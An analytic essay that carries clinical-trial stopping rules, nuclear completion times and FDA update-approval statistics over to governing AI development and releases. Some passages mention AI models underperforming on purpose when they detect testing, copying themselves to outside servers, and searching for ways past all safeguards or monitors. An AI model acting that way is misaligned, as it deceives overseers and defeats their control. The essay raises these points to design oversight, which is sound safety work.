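To write that rule, statisticians showed the committee's members a range of invented results and asked whether they would stop, continue or be unable to decide. *Monitoring and reporting of the Women's Health Initiative randomized hormone therapy trials* (Anderson, Kooperberg and colleagues, 2007) describes this exercise and the resulting plan. The plan set O'Brien–Fleming boundaries for twice-yearly analyses and allowed a 2.5% chance of falsely finding a benefit for heart disease and a 5% chance of falsely finding that the hormones caused breast cancer.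 Seven other outcomes shared another 5% chance of a false finding of harm. By the union bound, hormones with no effect would have had at most a 10% chance of crossing any harm boundary.

The plan also included a global index of benefit and risk. For each woman, it recorded the first of eight events: heart disease, stroke, a blood clot in the lung, breast cancer, endometrial cancer, colorectal cancer, a hip fracture or death from another cause. The committee would consider stopping for harm only if a disease crossed its own boundary and the index had a z-score below −1, where negative scores mean worse results on the hormones. The index gave a broken hip the same weight as a death. The statisticians considered weighting events by severity but could not settle on suitable weights.

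By late 1999, the committee monitoring the Women's Health Initiative trial of estrogen plus progestin was seeing small increases in heart attacks, strokes and blood clots, although the researchers had expected fewer heart attacks. According to NIH's *NHLBI Stops Trial of Estrogen Plus Progestin* (2002), few women had any one of these events, and the results had not crossed the safety boundary. The committee let the trial continue but had participants warned in 2000 and again in 2001. Wittes, Barrett-Connor and colleagues report in *Monitoring the randomized trials of the Women's Health Initiative* (2007) that the committee deliberated for several years over this unexpected harm.

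The tenth analysis used data up to 28 February 2002:

| Outcome | Hormones | Placebo | z-score | Harm boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 160 | 116 | −3.19 | −2.32 |
| Heart disease | 160 | 119 | −1.23 | −3.25 |
| Stroke | 120 | 80 | −2.33 | −3.25 |
| Blood clot in the lung | 66 | 31 | −2.17 | −3.25 |
| Colorectal cancer | 41 | 63 | +2.73 | −3.25 |
| Hip fracture | 42 | 61 | +1.89 | −3.25 |
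| Global index | 713 | 592 | −1.62 | −1.00 |

The breast cancer score and the global index had both crossed their boundaries. Statisticians added two more months of data to check whether this was a temporary fluctuation, and the breast cancer score weakened to −2.92 but stayed beyond its boundary. On 31 May 2002 the committee recommended stopping the trial, about three years early. The director of the sponsoring institute attended the meeting and accepted the recommendation.

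The committee had followed its rule, but the outcome depended on a choice the statisticians had made years earlier. They assumed that hormones would take a long time to affect cancer, so the breast cancer test gave little weight to differences soon after a woman joined, and full weight only after ten years. An ordinary, unweighted test gave −2.05, which would not have crossed the boundary. Because the statisticians had fixed the weights in advance, nobody could accuse the committee of picking the test that gave the stronger result. Similar weighting was less helpful in the heart disease test, where it discounted the early harm that occurred. The committee had responded in 1998 by asking to see unweighted results as well.

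*Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women* (Writing Group for the Women's Health Initiative Investigators, 2002) put the overall harm at 19 extra index events per 10,000 women per year. Total deaths did not differ between the groups. *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk* reports that later analyses suggested the risks may differ for younger women and those closer to menopause.

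The programme also tested oestrogen alone, in 10,739 women who had had a hysterectomy. In November 2003, the stroke score was close to its harm boundary (−2.54 against −2.79), while the index stood at 623 events in each group. The committee could not agree on a recommendation. The sponsor set up a separate committee to review the results, then ended the trial in February 2004, although no outcome had crossed a boundary.

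The funder of a British hormone therapy trial closed it against the advice of the trial's data monitoring committee. *The Women's international study of long-duration oestrogen after menopause (WISDOM)* records that the investigators argued for continuing, with the committee's support. The funder, the Medical Research Council, closed the trial in October 2002 after reviewing the American results.

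### Do trials that stop early exaggerate the benefit?

The main criticism of early stopping is that the published result exaggerates the benefit, which may mislead doctors. *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler et al., 2010) compared 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 similar trials that had not. On average, the relative risk (the rate of bad outcomes with the treatment divided by the rate without it) in the stopped trials was 0.71 times that in the others.

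If completed trials found that a treatment reduced bad outcomes by 20%, for example, trials stopped early would typically report a reduction of about 43%. The gap was largest in stopped trials with fewer than 500 events. It was as large in trials with a formal stopping rule as in those without one.

Defenders of early stopping reply that this comparison overstates the bias, because the completed trials are also a selected group. Trials that happen to get strong early results stop, so the early results of those that continue understate the treatment's effect on average. The earlier example was a 1,000-patient trial with one interim look at 500 patients and an O'Brien–Fleming-type function. If the drug works well enough that a trial with only a final analysis would have a 90% chance of showing it, about a quarter of trials with the interim look would stop early, and they would overstate the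 drug's effect by an average of 55%. The rest would understate it by an average of 9%. If researchers pooled all the trials and weighted each by its number of patients, the two errors would cancel exactly.

The reply shows that early stopping need not distort the evidence as a whole if researchers publish and combine all the trials. But this is little help to a doctor who has only the stopped trial to go on, or to an AI lab making a single release decision, because neither has other trials to offset the error.

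### A monitoring committee for AI development

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes arrangements that resemble a data monitoring committee. They are for a hypothetical scenario in which the US government runs a single project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human ability at every cognitive task. A risk-monitoring team would estimate the probability of each major harm at a series of checkpoints, such as before and after pre-training, before internal use, and before the model gains new permissions. A separate board of technical experts would decide whether to proceed.

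| Feature | Clinical trial | Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Rules set in advance | Charter and stopping boundaries | Checkpoints and thresholds for a pause |
| Who assesses the results | Committee | Risk-monitoring team and board |
| Who else sees them | Only the committee's statisticians | Technical teams and project leaders |
| Who decides | Sponsor, after advice | Board, by supermajority for major steps |
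| If the evidence is inconclusive | Trial usually continues | Development pauses |
| Basis for comparison | Usually a control group | None specified |

A private lab could adopt the first feature fairly easily. Before a training run, it could write a charter that lists the planned tests, the review dates and the results that would lead to a pause. It could also copy the exercise from the Women's Health Initiative by showing reviewers invented test reports and asking which ones would make them stop the run. This would bring out any disagreements early, when they are easier to resolve than after the model is finished and a launch date is set.

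Reviewers would also need to see the unredacted results, and the evaluation group METR has already examined internal evidence at Anthropic. Finding members may be harder. FDA's rules would exclude anyone with a continuing financial tie to the lab or a direct competitor. Hastings-Woodhouse also notes that expertise in catastrophic AI risk is much less established than in nuclear safety.

The proposal separates the people who estimate risk from those who manage it, because decisions about which risks are worth taking can distort the estimates. A trial committee does both jobs, and FDA wants it to see evidence of benefit as well as harm so that it can judge whether the risks are worthwhile. Separating the jobs makes more sense in AI, where the risk figure would be an estimate that people could skew up or down, rather than a count of actual cases like the cancers counted by the Women's Health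 Initiative committee.

The biggest difference is that an act of Congress would give the board in Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal binding authority to halt work. Technical teams would have to present a safety case (a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use) before each new stage. Any member of the technical staff could stop a training run immediately, though a longer pause would need approval from more senior people. In both hormone trials that ended without their committee's recommendation, the sponsor was more cautious than the committee. An AI lab under commercial pressure is more likely to want to continue against advice, so advisory power would probably protect the public less than it does in medicine. A lab could make its committee's decisions binding under company rules, but it could also rewrite those rules unless any change required outsiders'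 consent.

Committees may also act too slowly for AI development. In the first cardiac trial, the committee made its recommendation about eleven weeks after the data centre's warning. In the hormone trial, the process took about eight weeks from the first sign of a crossed boundary. A lab could train or release another model in that time. FDA doubts that committees are practical for very short trials, but suggests building in pauses, for example before each increase in dose. Planned pauses in AI development would serve the same purpose.

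Some drug companies use one committee for a whole development programme, so that it can consider a safety problem in one trial when it reviews the others. An AI lab that wanted to limit its cumulative risk would need a similar standing committee. That committee would also have to keep a running total of risk across models, whereas each clinical trial normally has its own error budget.

### What has no counterpart

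FDA distinguishes harms that a single case can reveal from those that show up only in a comparison. One case of some rare reactions is enough to implicate the drug. Older people have heart attacks anyway, so when an older patient has one, the committee must compare the rates in the two groups. AI harms divide in a similar way. If a model copied itself to an outside server, investigators could trace this to the model without a control group. But if online fraud rose by 10% in the months after a release, they would struggle to tell how much of the rise the model had caused.

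Researchers can sometimes create a partial control group by comparing a new model with its predecessor, or people who have access with people who don't. That may work for common harms that stay within one group, but not for a catastrophe, which would affect people who had never used the model. Even in medicine, committees don't always have a control group. RAPS's *Industry advises practical fixes* reports that AdvaMed, an association of medical device makers, complained that the FDA draft overlooks trials without one. The draft mentions such trials only briefly and suggests that they might use data from past patients. A lab has no equivalent data for a capability that no earlier model had.

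The data are also less trustworthy than in a drug trial. A drug's toxicity does not depend on whether it is being tested, but Hastings-Woodhouse warns that models may be able to tell tests from real use and deliberately underperform. The proposal concedes that there are no established methods for forecasting AI catastrophes, so the risk-monitoring team's probabilities would have much weaker support than a count of deaths.

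Finally, a lab can't stay blind to its own interim data, because engineers use test results to decide how to train the model next, while a drug company leaves the drug unchanged during a trial. As the nearest substitute, the committee could run some tests of its own and keep the questions and scores from the training team. The team couldn't then tune the model to those tests until the committee reported a failure. After that, a repaired model would need new tests.

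## Nuclear plants: a running limit on added risk

Damage to a reactor core is too rare at any one plant for engineers to estimate its rate by counting events, as a trial committee counts deaths, so they calculate its probability. Core damage frequency is the estimated probability, per year of operation, that a reactor's fuel will overheat badly enough to damage the core. It is a hazard rate, meaning the probability of failure per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses it to judge proposed changes to plants and to limit how long a reactor may run with safety equipment out of service. Those time limits are probably the closest existing thing to a harm budget that someone uses up and tracks by the hour.

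### How engineers calculate core damage frequency

The method is called probabilistic risk assessment. Engineers list the events that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe, fire, earthquake or power cut. For each event, they draw an event tree, which branches at every safeguard depending on whether it works. Each path through the tree ends either safely or in core damage. To find the probability that a safeguard fails, they draw a fault tree, working backwards from the failure to the broken parts and human errors that could cause it.

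Take an invented plant that loses outside power 0.04 times a year, or once every 25 years. Two diesel generators should then start, and each fails 5% of the time. If their failures were independent, both would fail 0.25% of the time. But a shared cause, such as contaminated fuel, can disable both at once. If shared causes account for one in twenty of each generator's failures, the chance that both fail almost doubles, to 0.48%. Suppose that the operators then fail to cool the core by other means 10% of the time. The frequency of core damage from this sequence is

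0.04 × 0.0048 × 0.1 ≈ 0.000019

or 19 in a million per year. Adding up every sequence that ends in core damage gives the plant's core damage frequency. If the others contribute 31 in a million, the total is 50 in a million.

The NRC's benchmark for core damage frequency is 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, or 100 in a million. It comes from safety goals adopted in 1986, which define an acceptable risk from nuclear power as 0.1% of the other risks the public faces. Core damage frequency stands in for a person's risk of dying of cancer years later. The frequency of a large early release of radioactive material stands in for the risk of a prompt death, and its benchmark is ten times lower. Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* describes the core damage figure as something American operators must demonstrate, but the NRC's guidance on plant changes treats it as a guideline.

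### How the NRC judges a change to a plant

That guidance is Regulatory Guide 1.174, the NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018). It applies when the owner of a plant asks to change the design or operating rules on which its licence rests. The guide sorts requests by how much they would add to the core damage frequency:

| Increase per year | How the NRC treats the request |
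|---|---|
| Less than 1 in a million | Considers it without requiring a calculation of the plant's total |
| 1 to 10 in a million | Considers it only if the total is reasonably shown to be below 100 in a million |
| More than 10 in a million | Would not normally consider it |

Whether a plant can request a given increase therefore depends on its total risk. A plant with a total of 50 in a million could ask for an increase of 4 in a million, while a plant at 120 in a million could not. The second plant could still propose an increase of 0.5 in a million, but the NRC would expect it to concentrate on reducing its risk. Requests must also pass a similar test for large early releases, with every figure ten times lower.

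These bands apply to each request, so an owner could split an increase of 12 in a million, which is normally too large, into three increases of 4 in a million. Under the guide, owners should therefore track cumulative risk. With each request, they should report the calculated effect of every change they have submitted for approval but not yet added to the plant's risk model. They should also report any arguments they made without numbers, the precautions they promised, and what later monitoring found. The NRC wants this record partly to see whether an owner uses risk assessment only to justify increases or also to find reductions.

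The guide sets no separate limit on the sum of all increases. A plant starting at 50 in a million could add 4 in a million twelve times and still be at 98. Apart from the benchmark, the only restraint is the judgement of reviewers, who look harder at requests near a boundary and expect the owner to explain the trend. Reductions in risk make room for later increases, which a budget that can only shrink does not allow.

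A request also has to meet conditions that don't depend on the calculation. The plant must keep several independent layers of protection and adequate safety margins, and the owner must monitor the effects of the change. The NRC considered a more generous policy and rejected it because the numbers are uncertain and new safety problems keep appearing even in a mature industry.

### Spending an allowance by the hour

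Every American plant has technical specifications, which list the equipment it needs and how long it may run without each item. An example in the NRC's *Final Revised Model Safety Evaluation* allows seven days to repair one part of a safety system. If the repair takes longer, the operators must bring the reactor to standby within six hours and to a cold shutdown within 36. A fixed limit like this stays the same regardless of how much the missing equipment matters at the time.

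A risk-informed completion time replaces the fixed limit with a calculated one. The rules come from NEI 06-09, a set of guidelines that the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry association, wrote and the NRC approved in 2007. The NRC's *Proposed Model Safety Evaluation for Plant-Specific Adoption of Technical Specifications Task Force* gives the main figures:

- The outage may add at most 10 in a million (10⁻⁵) to the probability of core damage.
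- Once it has added, or is expected to add, more than 1 in a million, the plant must take precautions, such as postponing other risky work.
- The plant may not choose a configuration in which the core damage frequency exceeds 1,000 in a million per year, however briefly.
- No calculated time may exceed 30 days.

Suppose that the invented plant takes one generator out of service for maintenance. A power cut now leads to core damage if the other generator fails and the operators can't cool the core by other means, so the frequency of that sequence rises from 19 to 200 in a million per year. The added hazard rate is 181 in a million per year. Divided by the 8,760 hours in a year, that is about 0.0207 in a million per hour. The permitted time is

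10 ÷ 0.0207 ≈ 484 hours

or about 20 days. Precautions would start after 48 hours.

The allowance runs out faster if the plant's condition gets worse:

| Condition of the plant | Added risk per year | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| One generator in planned maintenance | 181 in a million | 484 hours |
| One generator broken, cause unknown | 361 in a million | 242 hours |
| Generator in maintenance, then a backup pump fails after 240 hours | 781 in a million from then on | 57 more hours |

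The time halves in the second row because whatever broke the first generator might also affect the second, which raises the chance that the second fails from 5% to about 9.5%. When a plant has not yet worked out how far a fault extends, the NRC requires it either to include the possibility of a shared cause in the calculation or to take extra steps to protect the remaining equipment. This rule was missing from an earlier version of the programme, which the NRC suspended in 2016.

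In the third row, the pump failure raises the operators' chance of failing to cool the core from 10% to 40%. The plant has already used about half of its allowance and the clock does not restart, so it has 57 hours instead of the 112 that a fresh allowance would have given it. According to EPRI's *Risk-Managed Technical Specifications (RMTS) Guidelines* (2006), an industry draft of the rules, the clock returns to zero only when the plant has restored all the equipment that had passed its fixed limit, or has moved to a state where it doesn't need that equipment.

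After that, the next outage gets a new allowance of 10 in a million. Ten fully used allowances in a year would add 100 in a million, which equals the benchmark for the whole plant. To prevent this, the plant must periodically add up the risk it took by running past the fixed limits and compare the total with Regulatory Guide 1.174. In the example, the hours after the seventh day account for 6.5 in a million, so two such outages in a year would exceed 10 in a million, the normal maximum increase under the guide.

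A plant that exhausts the allowance for one outage must begin to shut down, but a plant whose yearly total is too high only has to address the problem through its corrective action programme. EPRI asked for the total at least once every two refuelling cycles, which can mean three or four years, so a plant may discover an excess long after it occurred.

### What an AI lab could copy

Suppose a lab uses an automated monitor to watch the AI agents that work on its own systems, and the monitor breaks down. The lab could require the agents to stop after a fixed limit of 24 hours without it, and allow more time only if a calculation showed the added risk was small. EPRI applies a plant's fixed limit whenever the plant can't calculate the risk of an outage. Under the same rule, a lab without a credible risk model would get no extension.

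For now, most labs would probably be in that position. To calculate an extension, a lab would need to know how often its agents attempt something dangerous, how often the remaining safeguards miss it, and how often a missed attempt causes serious harm. Nuclear engineers get the equivalent figures from long records of pumps, valves and generators, and they can observe a 5% failure rate in a few hundred tests. For an agent's catastrophic actions, the limit might be one in a million tasks. The calculation that required 368 tasks without a failure for a 1% limit would then require about 3.7 million.

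A reactor also stays much the same from year to year. The NRC expects the risk model to match the plant as built and operated, which is feasible when large changes are rare and need approval. An AI lab may change a model, its tools and its users within weeks, and each change could make the old estimates wrong.

The largest difference may be in the fault model. Engineers have studied for decades how a reactor loses cooling, and a broken pump does not disable the next safeguard. A capable AI system with a harmful aim, or a person misusing one, could search for a way past all the safeguards at once. A lab that multiplied the safeguards' separate failure rates, as the generator calculation would if it left out shared causes, could understate the risk many times over.

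Even nuclear risk models leave things out. The NRC distinguishes uncertainty about a model's numbers, its structure and what it omits. It considers the last kind difficult or impossible to measure, and gives the effect of how well an organisation is run as an example. The historical record is another reason for caution. At least five commercial power reactors have suffered severe core damage (one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima) in roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide. That is about 250 in a million per year, two and a half times the NRC's benchmark. These reactors had different designs and regulators, so the figure can't test any one plant's estimate. But the three at Fukushima failed after the same tsunami, which shows that a single cause can damage several reactors.

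### The dispute over numerical risk models for AI

Researchers have started to adapt nuclear methods to AI, but they agree little on how to do it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites methods for identifying and analysing AI risks that draw on nuclear power and aviation, but finds that the field lacks a stable scientific consensus. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that regulatory proposals increasingly call for risk assessment, while rigorous quantitative methods do not yet exist.

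The case for using rough numbers anyway is that a lab accepts some risk whenever it releases a model, whether or not it states a figure. Writing down an estimate makes the lab state which failures it considered and how likely it thinks each one is, so others can challenge the weakest assumption.

Stating the uncertainty can change the decision. Suppose a lab may take a risk of up to 0.5% on a release. Its median estimate is 0.4%, but it thinks there is a 5% chance that the true risk is above 4%. If its uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution, a common choice when an estimate could be wrong by a large factor, the average risk is about 1.1%, more than twice the limit. The NRC compares such averages with its guidelines, so a small chance of a very high risk counts against a request. It also expects plant owners to test whether other reasonable assumptions would change the result.

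The opposing argument is that a precise figure can make a dangerous decision look authorised. A lab that wants to release a model can choose the more convenient of two defensible assumptions, and halving one factor in a chain of multiplied factors halves the estimated risk. The stated uncertainty covers only the failures included in the risk model, so an omitted failure adds nothing to the total, however likely it is. A lab may also treat a limit as an entitlement, arguing that an estimated risk of 0.2% under a 0.5% limit leaves it free to add another 0.3%. Completion times show that risk calculations are used in practice to permit more risk, since the calculation in the example allowed the plant to run for 20 days instead of seven.

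This objection is strongest when a number is the main reason to go ahead. Rough estimates are more reliable for comparing options, because an error that affects both options often leaves their order unchanged. The NRC similarly considers completion times relatively insensitive to uncertainty, because the same errors tend to affect the plant with and without the missing equipment. But if power cuts were twice as common as we assumed for the invented plant, the added risk would double and the safe time would fall from 484 hours to 242. The calculation would still correctly show that a broken generator was worse than one in planned maintenance. A lab could likewise trust a rough model to rank two release plans before trusting it to show that either was safe enough.

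A regulator can also rely less on numerical thresholds. Behrens and Özcan describe the British approach, in which a nuclear operator must show in a safety case that it has reduced risks until any further reduction would cost far more than it was worth. This avoids some false precision, but it produces no figure that a lab could add up over ten releases.

Either approach would still need the outside checks that Koessler and colleagues recommend. Behrens and Özcan found that governments define acceptable risk in nuclear power, aviation, food and medicine, while AI companies largely govern themselves. American plants calculate their own completion times, but they must use methods the NRC has approved and get permission before using any others. Jackson and colleagues argue that AI risk models will also need independent evaluation, and institutions that can keep them up to date.

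## Medical software: approving one update after another

Updating a diagnostic program is far easier than altering a reactor. The FDA traditionally approved only "locked" medical algorithms, which stay the same after approval, and reviewed significant updates separately. In 2019 it proposed an alternative for software that learns from data. A company would say in advance what it planned to change and how it would test each change. If an update passed, the company could release it without asking the FDA again.

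The proposal did not specify the tests. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) treated the approvals as a long series of hypothesis tests and compared several policies for running them. One of their examples is ContaCT, a program that checks brain scans for blocked arteries. In its evaluation, it flagged 87% of the scans with a blockage (its sensitivity) and cleared 89% of those without one (its specificity). Its manufacturer might later train it on more images or add patients' medical records, and either change could make it better or worse.

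In Feng and colleagues' tests, the null hypothesis is that the update is unacceptable. An acceptable update must be better on at least one measure and no more than a set margin worse on the others. The margin lets a company trade a tiny loss of specificity for a large gain in sensitivity.

### Bio-creep

Bio-creep is the gradual decline that can occur when each new version only has to be "not much worse" than the last. The term comes from drug trials that compare each new treatment with the most recently accepted one. Take a program that detects 90% of strokes, under a rule that lets each update lose up to one percentage point of sensitivity. If the company uses the full allowance ten times, the result is:

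| Version | Sensitivity | Loss since previous version | Loss since original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | – | – |
| Update 1 | 89% | 1 point | 1 point |
| Update 2 | 88% | 1 point | 2 points |
| Update 5 | 85% | 1 point | 5 points |
| Update 10 | 80% | 1 point | 10 points |

Every update met the rule, but the program now misses 200 of every 1,000 strokes instead of 100. If the rule had compared each update with the original version, using the same margin, it would have blocked the second update.

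Requiring each update to improve one measure doesn't solve the problem. One update could lose a point of sensitivity and gain half a point of specificity, and the next could lose a point of specificity and gain half a point of sensitivity. After ten updates alternating this way, both measures would be 2.5 points lower. A company could do this without meaning to, for instance by simplifying its program to make it cheaper.

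Comparing every update with the original stops the creep, but each test is still another chance for an unacceptable update to pass.

### The false discovery rate and alpha-investing

The union bound could limit that risk by dividing the error budget among all the tests, but a company that plans to update its software indefinitely doesn't know how many tests there will be. It would also have to make each test very strict. Statisticians often use a more lenient measure, the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of certified items that should not have been certified. If R is the number of items certified and V the number certified wrongly, then

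false discovery rate = expected value of V ÷ R

and the share counts as zero when nothing is certified. *Generalized Alpha Investing* (2013) contrasts this with the family-wise error rate, the probability that V is at least one.

The difference is large in a long series. Suppose a company certifies 40 updates, each with an independent 5% chance of being unacceptable. The false discovery rate is 5%, but the chance that at least one of the 40 is unacceptable is 87%. The two measures are equal only when every candidate is unacceptable, because then any certification means that 100% of certified updates are unacceptable.

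Alpha-investing controls false discoveries when the number of tests is unknown. *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* (2016) credits it to the statisticians Foster and Stine. The tester starts with a balance no larger than the target error rate, here 5%, and chooses a significance level, a, for each test. If the candidate fails, the balance falls by a ÷ (1 − a), which is slightly more than a. If it passes, the balance rises by up to the target rate. The balance may never fall below zero.

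In this example, a lab risks half its balance on each test and earns 5% for each success:

| Test | Balance before | Significance level | Result | Balance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00% | 2.44% | Fails | 2.50% |
| 2 | 2.50% | 1.23% | Fails | 1.25% |
| 3 | 1.25% | 0.62% | Passes | 6.25% |
| 4 | 6.25% | 3.03% | Fails | 3.13% |

The third candidate had to meet a standard about four times stricter than the first, but its success left the lab with a larger balance than it started with. Without successes, the balance shrinks. If the lab tested every candidate at a level of 1%, the balance would cover four failures but not a fifth. If the lab instead risked half the balance each time, it would never reach zero, but only 0.005% would remain after ten straight failures. To show that a model takes a dangerous action in less than 1% of tasks, the lab would have needed 370 tasks without a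 dangerous action at the first test, and would need 1,057 at the eleventh. Statisticians call this loss of testing power "alpha-death".

The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds. *SAFFRON* (2018) notes that the original method provably controls only a modified false discovery rate, which is the expected number of false certifications divided by the sum of a constant and the expected number of all certifications. Suppose nine series in ten each produce 20 correct certifications and the tenth produces a single wrong one. The ordinary false discovery rate is 10%, but the modified rate, with a constant of one, is 0.5%. *SAFFRON* offers a version that controls the ordinary rate if the tests are independent.

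For safety decisions, a bigger problem is that alpha-investing lets past successes increase the allowance for future mistakes. This is reasonable when mistakes do little harm, as when a company tests thousands of web page designs. But ten safe releases don't make a catastrophe at the eleventh any less harmful. A lab could also submit easy updates to increase its allowance, which matters for any attempt to apply alpha-investing to certified deployments.

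### Two measures of bad approvals

Feng and colleagues adapted these ideas to software updates. They call an approval bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any previously approved version, so their definition covers bio-creep as well as chance errors.

Their stricter measure, the bad approval count, is the expected number of bad approvals within a moving time window. It is never smaller than the probability of at least one bad approval in the window. The policy that controls it compares each candidate with every approved version, from oldest to newest, and rejects the candidate if it fails any comparison. A candidate can stay under review for several periods while data arrive. An error-spending function divides the candidate's error allowance among the repeated tests.

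The policy keeps the sum of the significance levels of all candidates in the window below a fixed limit. When an old test leaves the window, its share becomes available again. This avoids alpha-death, but the limit then applies to each window rather than to the product's lifetime. With monthly updates, a 15-month window and a limit of 0.2, eight successive windows would cover ten years and allow 1.6 bad approvals on average.

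The second measure is a pair of ratios, the bad approval ratio and the bad benchmark ratio, for regulators who would tolerate an occasional decline in a product that improves overall. A benchmark is an approved version that has proved better than the previous benchmark, with no loss allowed on any performance metric. The bad approval ratio is the number of bad approvals in the window divided by one plus the number of new benchmarks. The bad benchmark ratio divides the number of versions wrongly named as benchmarks by the same total.

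The corresponding policy controls modified forms of both ratios, and each new benchmark it finds adds to its error allowance. With a limit of 0.2 and two new benchmarks in the window, the tests may use up to 0.6 in total. Ordinary approvals add nothing, because a company could otherwise build up allowance by switching back and forth between two nearly equal versions.

### How the policies performed

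Feng and colleagues simulated a diagnostic program with a margin of five percentage points for both sensitivity and specificity. They compared four simpler policies with their own two, which each had a limit of 0.2 and a window of 15 periods. Two of the simpler policies tested each update at the 5% level, one against the latest approved version and the other against the original.

In the first scenario below, each proposed update was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other. In the second, the proposals improved for 15 periods and then alternately worsened and improved. In the third, every proposal was meant to be four points better on both measures than the version in use. The table gives sensitivity at the end of the first two scenarios and average sensitivity over the third.

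| Policy | Steady decline | Mixed updates | Large improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | Uninformative | 71.1% | 79.0% |
| Compare with latest version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| Compare with original | 77.9% | 74.9% | 77.9% |
| Limit bad approval count | 77.8% | 79.9% | 75.3% |
| Limit bad approval and benchmark ratios | 77.7% | 79.9% | 75.7% |
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% |

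Comparing each update only with the latest version led to bio-creep in the first scenario, with a loss of about seven points. Comparing only with the original failed in the second scenario because the original was poor, so a later version could lose most of the gains and still pass. The two new policies avoided both problems.

They were slower to approve good updates. In the third scenario, the policy that limited the bad approval count approved about three updates on average, compared with 18 when the company could release everything and 16 when it compared updates only with the original. Most of the missing approvals probably mattered little, since three gains of four points are enough to raise sensitivity from 68% to 80%, the level every updating policy reached by the end. The main drawback was delay, which made average sensitivity about two points lower than under the policy that compared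 each update with the latest version. The paper's text reports a 4% gap between the final models of two policies, but its results table shows none.

Feng and colleagues ran each scenario only 50 times, so they could see no bad approvals by chance. If 6% of runs contained one, all 50 would still be clean about 5% of the time. They also acknowledge that their policies can't control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. They suggest that experts review the product thoroughly every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between. Later schemes for self-modifying AI systems try to make an error budget last for a system's whole lifetime.

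### When the patients change

The 2019 guarantees assume that all the data are independent samples from one unchanging population, which is rarely true in hospitals. Patients, equipment and medical practice change, and doctors may behave differently once they start to trust a program. Feng and colleagues tested a case in which the ranking of the versions kept changing, so updates that looked better during testing were worse afterwards. Their stricter policy ended with a sensitivity of 63%, while the original version would have reached 77% if left alone.

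*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) assumes only that the population changes by no more than a set amount between periods, not that it stays constant. Its method also lets the program abstain and refer the patient to a doctor, for a fixed penalty. The method runs several approval strategies at once, ranging from approving everything to always abstaining, and gives more weight to those with lower losses. If two strategies started with equal weight, then at the learning rate typical of the simulations, one with an average loss of 0.3 would have 4% of the weight of one with an average loss of 0.1 after ten periods.

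With suitable settings, the method keeps the average loss below the loss assigned to abstaining plus a margin, so it is closer to a harm budget than an error budget. In four simulated scenarios, a version with 12 strategies did at least as well as the best fixed strategy. Feng also used intensive care records from 2009 to 2019 to test the method on predicting which patients would die in hospital. A program that never changed became less accurate, its loss rising from 0.08 to 0.10, while the method kept the average loss at about 0.08.

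The method has limits that would matter more for AI labs than for makers of medical software. It needs a representative sample of correctly labelled cases in every period, and it assumes that the loss on any one case has a known maximum. Both conditions are more realistic for misdiagnoses than for catastrophes. Abstaining works only if someone else can safely take over the task.

### The FDA's rules for planned updates

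In December 2022, Congress wrote the FDA's idea of a predetermined change control plan into law. In the plan, a manufacturer describes its intended updates, the tests each must pass, and the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can release updates that follow it without a new application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan should include, and the FDA issued the current version in August 2025.

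The 2024 text recommends that manufacturers test each modified device against both the original and the last modified version, and describe the cumulative impact of all the planned changes. In one example, a manufacturer wants to reduce false alarms from software that warns of sudden deterioration in hospital patients. Sensitivity must stay within a set margin of the original device's, so the total permitted loss stays the same however many updates follow.

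The guidance recommends "only a limited number of modifications" but sets no numerical limit, and a single listed modification, such as retraining on new data, could recur every month or even continuously. It also sets no limit on the total error rate across tests of successive updates. A manufacturer that retrained monthly for five years and tested each version at the 5% level could follow its plan exactly and still have a high chance of releasing at least one unacceptable update.

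The fixed reference can also change. Many devices reach the market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device, called the predicate. The FDA notes in the 2024 text that the law requires a comparison with the predicate as it was before any changes under its plan. But once the FDA clears a new application for the updated device, that device can itself become a predicate, so small losses could accumulate from one clearance to the next. The FDA would see the device's current performance each time, which might reveal the trend, but it does not intend to re-review the updates made under the earlier plan.

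### A fixed reference for AI models

An AI lab could also compare each new model with both the original and its predecessor. Suppose it measures how often its models refuse dangerous requests and allows a drop of up to one percentage point in each comparison. If the original model refused 97% and the latest refuses 99%, a candidate that refuses 97.5% passes against the original but fails against its predecessor. If the refusal rate instead falls from 97% to 96.4% and then to 95.8%, each new model passes against its predecessor, but the last one fails against the original.

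However, the original model may be a poor standard, because it might have been unsafe itself or too weak to attempt the dangerous tasks that a later model can complete. If two models each comply with 3% of dangerous requests but only one can give useful help with a biological weapon, that one is riskier. For such capabilities, the fixed reference should be an absolute limit, such as a maximum rate of dangerous actions, and the lab should tighten it if a successful action would do more harm.

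Tests also become less reliable over time, because questions leak into training data and developers learn what the tests reward. The lab would then need new tests, and would have to keep the original model usable so that it could run them on that model too. If the lab has to replace the reference model, it should carry forward the loss already used, because a fresh allowance would let bio-creep begin again. For example, a series that had lost 0.6 points of a one-point allowance would have 0.4 points left against the new reference.

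## Self-modifying AI systems: error budgets for a whole lifetime

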